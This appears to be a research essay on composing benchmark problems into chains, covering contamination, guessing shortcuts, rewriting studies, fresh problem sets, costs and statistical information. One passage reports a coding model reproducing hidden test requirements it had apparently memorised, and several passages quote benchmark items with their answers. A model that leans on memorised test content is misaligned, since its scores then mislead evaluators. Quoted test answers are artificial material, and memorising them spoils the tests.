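In a strict chain, a model should get the last answer right only if it has got all the earlier ones right. *R-HORIZON* checked this by marking the same replies in two ways, one requiring every answer to be right and the other only the last. The R1-Qwen models scored far higher when only the last answer counted, and the difference grew with the length of the chain. They often solved a problem after failing an earlier one that supplied a number it needed. *R-HORIZON* tentatively attributes this to contamination.

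Guessing could produce the same pattern. The weakest link in the four-problem chain is the last, which hides the value that ω, a number whose 13th power is 1, must not take. The problem asks for the remainder when the following product is divided by 1,000:

(2 − 2ω⁰ + ω⁰) × (2 − 2ω¹ + ω²) × … × (2 − 2ω¹² + ω²⁴)

For 12 of the 13 possible values of ω, the product is 8,321 and the remainder is 321. The exception is ω = 1, which makes the product 1 and so must be excluded. If a model wrongly gets 700 for the third problem, the condition in the prompt becomes ω ≠ −20, which is true of every possible ω. The model can still get 321 without guessing the correct value to exclude, by ignoring the condition and using a typical ω.

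Mistakes in reading the replies could add to the count, because a misread earlier answer looks like a failure followed by a success.

The growing difference between the two scores is not strong evidence of contamination either. Suppose a model solves each problem 80% of the time when it has the right hidden number, and gets the right answer 10% of the time when it has the wrong one, for whatever reason. If Lᵢ is the chance that answer i is right, then:

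Lᵢ₊₁ = 0.8 × Lᵢ + 0.1 × (1 − Lᵢ)

| Problems in the chain | Last answer right | All answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 64% |
| 4 | 49% | 41% |
| 8 | 37% | 17% |
| 16 | 34% | 3% |

After an earlier mistake, one lucky answer gives the model the right number for the next link. A few guessable links could therefore produce a large difference on long chains. *R-HORIZON* doesn't report how many of the unexpected successes came from such links, so its result shows that the chains have shortcuts but not which ones the models used.

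### Tests with changed numbers

Compositional GSM provides the best evidence that contamination doesn't explain low scores on chains. Most of the models tested did about as well on the altered questions as on the originals. A model that relied on remembered answers should have done much worse on the altered ones, so Hosseini and colleagues concluded that leaked test questions didn't explain the large gaps on pairs.

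This is convincing evidence against remembered answers in the models they tested in 2024, but it doesn't rule out remembered methods, because the altered questions need the same steps as the originals. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some models had become too specialised in GSM8K-style questions. Training small models to follow instructions raised their scores much more on GSM8K than on pairs, which fits that explanation. The finding about remembered answers may not hold for newer models such as ERNIE-5.5-Flash, which can recite most of GSM8K.

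*GeoLaux* (2025) found the same thing in geometry. It changed the numbers in 159 problems, and people checked the new versions. Models' scores didn't change significantly, and the models almost never gave the original answers. But these problems came from a new benchmark, so models were less likely to have memorised them than the problems in GSM8K.

Recent coding agents have done worse on altered tasks than on the originals. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of a set of 89 software tasks, but 62.5% of versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changes may have caused some of the drop by making the tasks harder.

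Kimi's written reasoning is more direct evidence. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach without giving vocal ranges, but its hidden tests checked for specific ones. When the testers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four ranges. A language-model judge found signs of such hidden requirements in 9 of Kimi-K3.1-Pro's 63 ordinary attempts, and in 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. Joined computer tasks normally keep their evaluators, so a remembered test requirement would still help in a chain, as a remembered answer does.

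### How memory distorts the expected score

Contamination can make a model look worse at combining problems than it is. Suppose a model has no difficulty combining problems, can work out 70% of the seeds, and has memorised the answers to two-thirds of the rest. It scores 90% on single problems, so the product baseline for chains of five is 59%. If it doesn't recognise the memorised problems when they are in a chain, it has to work out all five, and it solves only about 17% of the chains (0.7⁵). The horizon residual is then 1.26, larger than the 0.83 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking on the 2025 competition problems.

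Answer-changing chains have this problem if the tester calculates the baseline from the original questions instead of the altered ones, as Motwani and colleagues did for GSM8K.

In answer-preserving chains, memorisation can also have the opposite effect and hide a real weakness. If the model still recognises the problems, its score on the chains rises too. This might be why Qwen3-235B-Thinking's score matched the prediction only on chains of problems from the older competition.

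### Whether rewriting removes contamination

Researchers have tested many ways of rewriting old questions so that memorised answers no longer help. The most informative studies deliberately train a model on test questions and measure how much its score improves on the rewritten versions.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tried 20 rewriting methods on ten models and five benchmarks. They measured two things, each as a share of questions:

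- Fidelity is how often a model that hasn't seen the test gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and rewritten versions of a question.
- Resistance is how often a model gets the same result on a rewritten question before and after training on the original.

None of the 16 methods that keep a question's meaning, such as paraphrasing or translation, had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on all the benchmarks. On GSM8K, the best method's resistance was 0.77 after light training on the test, compared with 0.75 for the unchanged questions.

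Methods that change a question's meaning did better. On the exam questions in MMLU, their resistance was 0.91 to 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the unchanged questions. Their fidelity was only 0.66 to 0.70, so the changed questions often tested something different or were easier or harder than the originals. That matters less for composition, which is meant to make problems harder. But Sun and colleagues tried these methods only on multiple-choice questions, and a language model wrote the new answers, so people still had to check them.

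The most recent controlled study, *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, September 2026), trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions and used another 100 as a comparison. Training raised scores on the original wording of the trained questions by 25 points relative to the comparison questions, and on unseen paraphrases by 19 points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore remained when the questions were reworded, although the 95% interval runs from half to slightly more than all of it.

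The paraphrases kept the numbers and answers, so the models could have remembered either the answer or the method. In a second, more specific experiment on the science questions in ARC, Opoku and Banahene trained one model on questions paired with the text of the right option. Its scores rose by 49 points on the original questions and 51 points on versions with only the question reworded, but by only 24 points when the options were reworded too.

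Neither study tested chains, and Opoku and Banahene's models had fewer than two billion parameters and were trained on a high concentration of leaked questions. But the ARC experiment, like answer-preserving chaining, changed what surrounded each question and kept the answer. Its result is good reason to expect that much of the benefit of memorisation remains after such chaining.

A common way to check for contamination is to see whether a model does better on the original wording of a problem than on a paraphrase. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) uses this comparison and finds little effect on rankings, but the comparison would miss most of the gain from contamination if that gain carries over to the paraphrase. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, ERNIE fell from first to last of four when every leaked item was counted as wrong.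 That is a harsh correction, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items anyway.

### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effects of memory, guessing and difficulty in combining problems by building each chain in four versions, using either old or newly written seeds and either preserving or changing the answers. The seeds would need solutions in code so that a program could calculate the changed answers. Researchers would also test every altered problem on its own to give each version its own product baseline.

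If models have trouble combining problems, they should score below the baseline in all four versions. Remembered answers should help only with old seeds, and mainly when the answers are preserved. If changing the answers lowered the score from 60% to 45% on old seeds and from 52% to 47% on new ones, remembered answers would account for about 10 of the 15 points lost on old seeds. The other 5 match the drop on new seeds, which can't come from memory. With 500 chains in each version, the standard error of that 10-point estimate would be about 4.5 points, which is just small enough to detect an effect of this size.

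The wrong answers would also help show whether models rely on memory. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) points out that a model that does so should tend to give the old answer even after an edit changes the problem's meaning. If models often answered 10 to the bakery problem when the correct answer was 8, memory would be the likely cause.

As a final check for weak links, the researchers would delete the line that defines the hidden number and measure how often models still answered correctly, much as Trivedi and colleagues did when they blanked out linking names. Success on new seeds would mean that models could guess the number or didn't need it. A much higher success rate on old seeds would suggest memorisation.

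### Private and fresh problems

The third premise is probably false for old public seeds with preserved answers. But having experts write the problems doesn't protect a benchmark either, once the problems are public. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash could recite 34.6% of the main GPQA set with the answers. Expert-written benchmarks get their protection from keeping problems private or replacing them often.

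Keeping problems private stops a model from memorising those exact problems. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, list four other ways in which a score can be contaminated:

- The training data includes the documents from which the experts wrote the questions.
- The question asks the model to predict something that had already happened by the time of its training.
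- The problem is new but follows a familiar pattern.
- The model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

Training on some of a benchmark's problems can raise a model's score on the others. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a model on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it hadn't seen. When such problems made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is a realistic share, scores on unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, so the models had learned how to do this particular test. Experts can't prevent this by writing private problems in an old format.

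MathArena, the platform run by Dekoninck and colleagues, relies on fresh problems instead. It began with problems from new mathematics competitions, used before models had trained on them. It has since retired all its competition benchmarks because of saturation and concerns about contamination. It now releases monthly sets of ArXivMath questions, taken from new research papers, and removes each set from the active benchmark after three months. Models answer without internet access because the papers containing the answers are public.

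Dekoninck and colleagues report that models almost always score about the same on sets from before and after the model's release, which suggests that contamination is low. However, the active sets have only about 50 questions each. For a model that scores around 80%, chance could produce a difference of up to 15 points between two sets, so a moderate effect of contamination on a single model could go unnoticed. Keeping the sets fresh also takes constant work and money, and MathArena skipped its July 2026 set because it couldn't pay to create and run it.

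Test makers can protect composed items in the same ways. Swayne keeps 30 of Relay-Bench's 31 problems private, so models can use web search during the test without finding the answers. But if a chain's seeds are public, keeping the chain private protects only the combination. With 809 and 204 already in the training data, a model could still recall both answers when given an unpublished chain. The seeds have to be private or new as well, which means somebody has to write them.

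## What each method costs and how much information it buys

Each benchmark item costs money to write, to check, and to run on each new model. Composition saves the most on writing because the problems already exist. Whether it gives more information per dollar also depends on the costs of checking and running, and on how much we learn from the composed items.

### Writing and checking

Wan and colleagues estimated what OpenAI must have spent on GDPval, its set of professional tasks. OpenAI reports that five people reviewed each task on average. Wan and colleagues assumed that each review took 109 minutes and that reviewers earned the average wage in their occupation. They then added up the cost for all 44 occupations:

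30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109/60 hours × average hourly wage

The total is $566,296, or about $430 per task. Their own generated queries, at least 50 for each of 43 occupations, cost less than $1,000, or under 50 cents each.

Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in the GDPval cost figure as low to medium. The 109 minutes is how long people took to review a model's finished work, rather than a new task. The researchers also had no data on how long the tasks took to write, so they think the true cost is probably higher. The cheap queries are simpler than GDPval's tasks but give some of the same information. Within an occupation, model scores on the two sets have an average rank correlation of 0.67.

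Other generated sets are cheaper still. *A²RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains generated puzzles in which a model must work out a hidden rule from examples. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write questions about recent images. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) contains generated ambiguous questions about company accounts. The textbook problems by Islam and colleagues also belong in this group.

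| Set | Items | Cost of generating them | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench-Live, by Liu and colleagues | 5,900 | about $30 | $0.005 |
| A²RBench, by Ma and colleagues | 1,054 | $16.86 | $0.016 |
| Textbook problems, by Islam and colleagues | 1,854 | $515 | $0.28 |
| FinInteract, by Wang and colleagues | 173 | about $54 | $0.31 |

Ma and colleagues compare their cost of 1.6 cents per generated problem with $25 to $50 for a puzzle in ARC, a well-known hand-made set, and $8 to $12 for a GSM8K problem. They estimated the human costs from an assumed rate of $50 an hour and a guess at the time per problem, because the actual spending on both benchmarks is unpublished. Even if an ARC puzzle cost only $2.50, a tenth of their low estimate, it would still cost more than 150 times as much as a generated one.

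The FinInteract figure of 31 cents covers only language model fees, not the cost of collecting company filings or paying people to spot-check 10% to 20% of the accepted items. About half of it pays for rejected passages, because the pipeline accepted only 11.3% of the passages it tried. The unit costs are rough because they come from trial runs on 20 and six passages.

Checking problems can cost far more than generating them. Experts spent 118 hours inspecting 290 of the textbook problems, about 24 minutes each. At $50 an hour, that would cost $5,900, more than 11 times the cost of generating all 1,854 problems. Each inspection would cost about $20, compared with 28 cents to generate a problem. Inspecting the whole set at the same pace would take about 750 hours and cost about $37,000.

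Writing tasks by hand can take much longer than that. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) cites more than 40 hours of work by software maintainers for each task in FrontierCode, a coding benchmark. At $50 an hour, each task would cost over $2,000. All these expert costs are estimates based on wages or hours, so actual payments may differ.

### What joining costs

None of the four sets in the table joins existing test problems, and direct figures for joining are scarce. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the closest figure, $1.14 in language-model fees for 202 "composite" tasks about networks, or about half a cent each. But a language model wrote new specifications and code for those tasks, so this method too is closer to generating problems than to joining existing ones.

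We can roughly estimate the cost of a joining method from its steps. To build answer-preserving chains, *R-HORIZON* asks a language model whether each whole number in a problem is essential. Suppose there are 500 seed problems with five whole numbers each, and each check uses 1,000 tokens at $10 per million. The checks would cost $25. A program can then do the subtractions for practically nothing, so 500 chains would cost about five cents each.

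Answer-changing chains can need more human work. Hosseini and colleagues edited about a quarter of their 1,200 altered questions. At ten minutes per edit and $50 an hour, those edits would cost $2,500, or about $2 per pair. The total is still far below the likely cost of writing 1,200 new problems, but the cost per pair is about 40 times my five-cent figure for answer-preserving chains.

### What running costs

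Running an agent benchmark can cost more than building it. *DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, reports that generating a task costs 40 to 70 cents, one attempt costs $3 to $6, and marking the attempt costs another 27 cents. Testing ten models once each would therefore cost $33 to $63 per task, so generating the tasks for free would reduce the total by less than 3%.

Longer tasks cost even more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), an attempt costs $48.40 on average, and a full run costs from $285 for the cheapest model to $30,581 for GPT-6 Astra. Spending rises as a task goes on because models resend a growing history at every step. The first hour of work accounts for 18% of spending and 58% of solved tasks, while the third accounts for 51% of spending and 21% of solved tasks. A tester could save most of the money by stopping after an hour, but would lose the slower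 successes, which may be the ones that separate strong models.

Joining tasks also makes a benchmark more expensive to run. Testing a model on all the desktop chains by Siu and colleagues requires 5.6 times as many task attempts as testing it once on each seed task.

### Many combinations from few problems

The 28 usable problems from one year of the AIME competition can form 98,280 different sets of five, even ignoring order, but all of these sets depend on the same 28 problems. A model that always solves 26 of the problems and always fails the other two will solve every problem in 67% of the sets. If the competition had replaced one of those 26 with a problem that the model can't solve, the figure would be 54%.

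Running all 98,280 sets would measure either percentage almost perfectly, but the tester would need more seeds to find out whether those 28 problems were unusually easy or hard for the model. One badly rewritten seed would also affect the 18% of sets that contain it.

Statisticians describe this kind of overlap with an effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give an equally precise average. If n items come in equal groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is:

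n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

A²RBench has 1,054 items but only 72 underlying rules, or about 15 items per rule. If the correlation within a rule were 0.5, the set would give about as much information as 135 independent items. The cost would then be about 12 cents per independent item, compared with 1.6 cents per actual item, which is still very cheap. The formula doesn't apply directly to chains, because one chain belongs to several overlapping groups, but reusing seeds also reduces the information per item.

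New combinations are more useful for studying how models handle linked problems, because each new pair tests a new link even if both problems have appeared before. A thousand chains built from 28 seed problems can help show whether models lose track of earlier results, though the finding might not hold for other kinds of problem.

### What joining adds near the ceiling

Joining problems seems especially useful when models are close to a perfect score. If one model solves 99% of single problems and another solves 98%, and success on each problem is independent of success on the others, they will complete about 90% and 82% of ten-problem chains, so the gap grows from one percentage point to almost nine.

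The wider gap is no easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose each model attempts 1,000 different problems. Marking the problems separately gives the one-point gap a standard error of 0.54 points, while grouping them into 100 chains of ten gives the 8.7-point gap a standard error of 4.9 points. Either way, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly too small to rule out chance at the usual significance level.

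All-or-nothing scoring can't add information here because it only summarises the ten separate results. A chain with one mistake and a chain with six both score zero. For a chain of k independent problems with pass rate p, the share of the information about p that survives is:

k × p^(k−1) / (1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1))

Information is used here in the statistical sense, so doubling it halves the variance of an estimate. The share cannot exceed 1 because the denominator has k terms, each at least p^(k−1).

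| Pass rate on single problems | Ten-problem chains completed | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 96% |
| 98% | 82% | 91% |
| 90% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 11% | 30% |

Chaining problems loses little information when a model solves nearly all of them, because a failed chain then usually contains just one mistake. When the model solves 80% of individual problems, a chain of ten provides only as much information as three problems marked separately. A tester can avoid this loss by marking every answer in the chain as well as the whole chain.

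Any new information must come from how the parts affect each other. Suppose two models both solve 99% of single problems, but one solves only 97% of the problems when they are chained. The models will complete about 90% and 74% of ten-problem chains. With 100 chains, that gap is more than three standard errors. Testing the models on single problems could not separate them, no matter how many problems were used. The horizon residual measures this kind of shortfall.

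If the problems in a chain don't affect each other, lengthening the chain is a poor way to keep a test hard. A model that solves 99% of single problems would complete half of all 69-problem chains. If one in a thousand seed problems had a wrong answer key, the errors would spoil about 7% of these chains.

### Models that score alike on single problems

REST, which puts several unrelated questions in one prompt, provides good evidence that joining can reveal new differences. Because Pan and colleagues mark each answer separately, a fall can't come from multiplying pass rates. They tested 34 models in 2025, and these are some of the results on MATH500:

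| Model | One question per prompt | Three to nine questions per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.0% | 92.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 97.2% | 69.9% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 94.6% | 89.0% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 93.0% | 66.8% |
| AReaL-boba-RL-7B | 95.0% | 60.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 93.8% | 83.3% |

R1-Qwen-7B trails R1-Qwen-32B by 1.6 points, about one standard error, when each prompt contains a single question, and by 22 points when each prompt contains several. Neighbouring questions share prompts, so their results are not fully independent, but the 22-point gap would still be almost three standard errors if every nine questions counted as one.

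Some rankings also changed. AReaL-boba-RL-7B, a version of R1-Qwen-7B with further training, scores two points higher than the original on single questions but six points lower when each prompt contains several questions.

The extra information mostly concerns how models manage a long reply. R1-Qwen-7B spent much of its reasoning on the first question, leaving less for the others. On competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 often skipped questions, while a smaller model, Light-R1-7B, tended to repeat itself endlessly or run out of space. Raising the limit on reply length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference overall. These weaknesses matter much more to someone who gives a model a list of jobs than to someone who asks one question at a time.

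The drop in score also depends on how difficult the questions are. On GSM8K, R1-Qwen-7B lost less than half a point when it answered several questions at once. Models that now solve competition problems easily might also lose very little, so the 2025 results don't show that REST would separate the leading models of late 2026.

REST also costs more to run. Its four multi-question levels on MATH500 require 12,000 answers per model, compared with 500 for the ordinary test. Spending the same money on repeated single questions would measure the 1.6-point gap more precisely but could not reveal the 22-point gap.

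### How long an expensive set stays useful

Expert-written problems can test knowledge and methods that no existing problem covers, but their makers have less and less time to get enough use from them to justify the expense. FrontierMath came out in November 2024, and by September 2026 the best score on it was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026). Greg Burnham estimates that GPQA, whose questions are much easier, lasted about two years, so FrontierMath's harder problems did not make it last longer.

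Software benchmarks can stop separating the leading models sooner, as SWE-Bench Pro did after eight months. A $500,000 benchmark costs about $21,000 per useful month if it lasts two years and about $62,000 if it lasts eight months. A short life would add even more to the monthly cost of the more expensive kinds of test that Epoch AI recommends.

A saturated expert-written set is still useful as a source of seed problems. A model that solves 94% of FrontierMath problems would complete about 54% of ten-problem chains if its results on the parts were independent. A score of 54% would therefore add no information about the model's mathematical ability, but a lower score would. The test maker could check for this shortfall without paying mathematicians to write more problems.

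### A budget for checked chains

A test maker could combine the two methods by using a program to join the seeds into chains and paying experts to check the seeds and a sample of the chains. The budget below is for 500 answer-preserving chains of five problems each, built from 250 existing problems that each appear ten times. It assumes that experts cost $100 an hour, twice the rate used above, and that each model answer uses 10,000 tokens at $10 per million.

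| Step | Amount of work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check the seeds | 250 problems, two experts each, 24 minutes per check | $20,000 |
| Settle disagreements and repair problems | 25 problems, one hour each | $2,500 |
| Build the chains | Language-model checks and a program | $100 |
| Check a random sample of chains | 100 chains, 12 minutes each | $2,000 |
| Run ten models | 2,500 chained and 2,500 single answers per model | $5,000 |
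| Total | | $29,600 |

If the experts find no faulty joins in the sample of 100, the test maker can be fairly confident that fewer than 3% of the chains have one. A single wrong key that both experts miss would spoil ten of the 500 chains, or 2%.

The model's answers to the single problems give the product baseline. A model that solves 98% of these problems should complete about 90% of the chains. Allowing for chance in both measurements, a chain score below about 87% would be good evidence that joining the problems makes them harder for that model.

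If an expert needs a full day to write a new problem, as one contributor did to rework a physics calculation for Chandra and colleagues, each problem would cost about $880 with the same two checks. The $24,600 that the hybrid costs before any model runs would pay for only 28 new problems.

The saving is much smaller if the seeds have to be private. Writing all 250 from scratch would add $200,000 at the same rate. Each seed would still appear in ten chains, but most of the budget would go to expert writing, which composition is meant to avoid.

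A small pilot can show whether the checking is worth paying for. Running three models on 100 unchecked chains, with the same number of single answers, would cost about $300 and could detect a shortfall of roughly eight points from the baseline. If the shortfall is larger, the test maker should inspect the failed chains for faulty joins before spending $20,000 on the seeds. If all three models score close to the baseline, trying longer chains or different seeds would be a better next experiment than a full check.
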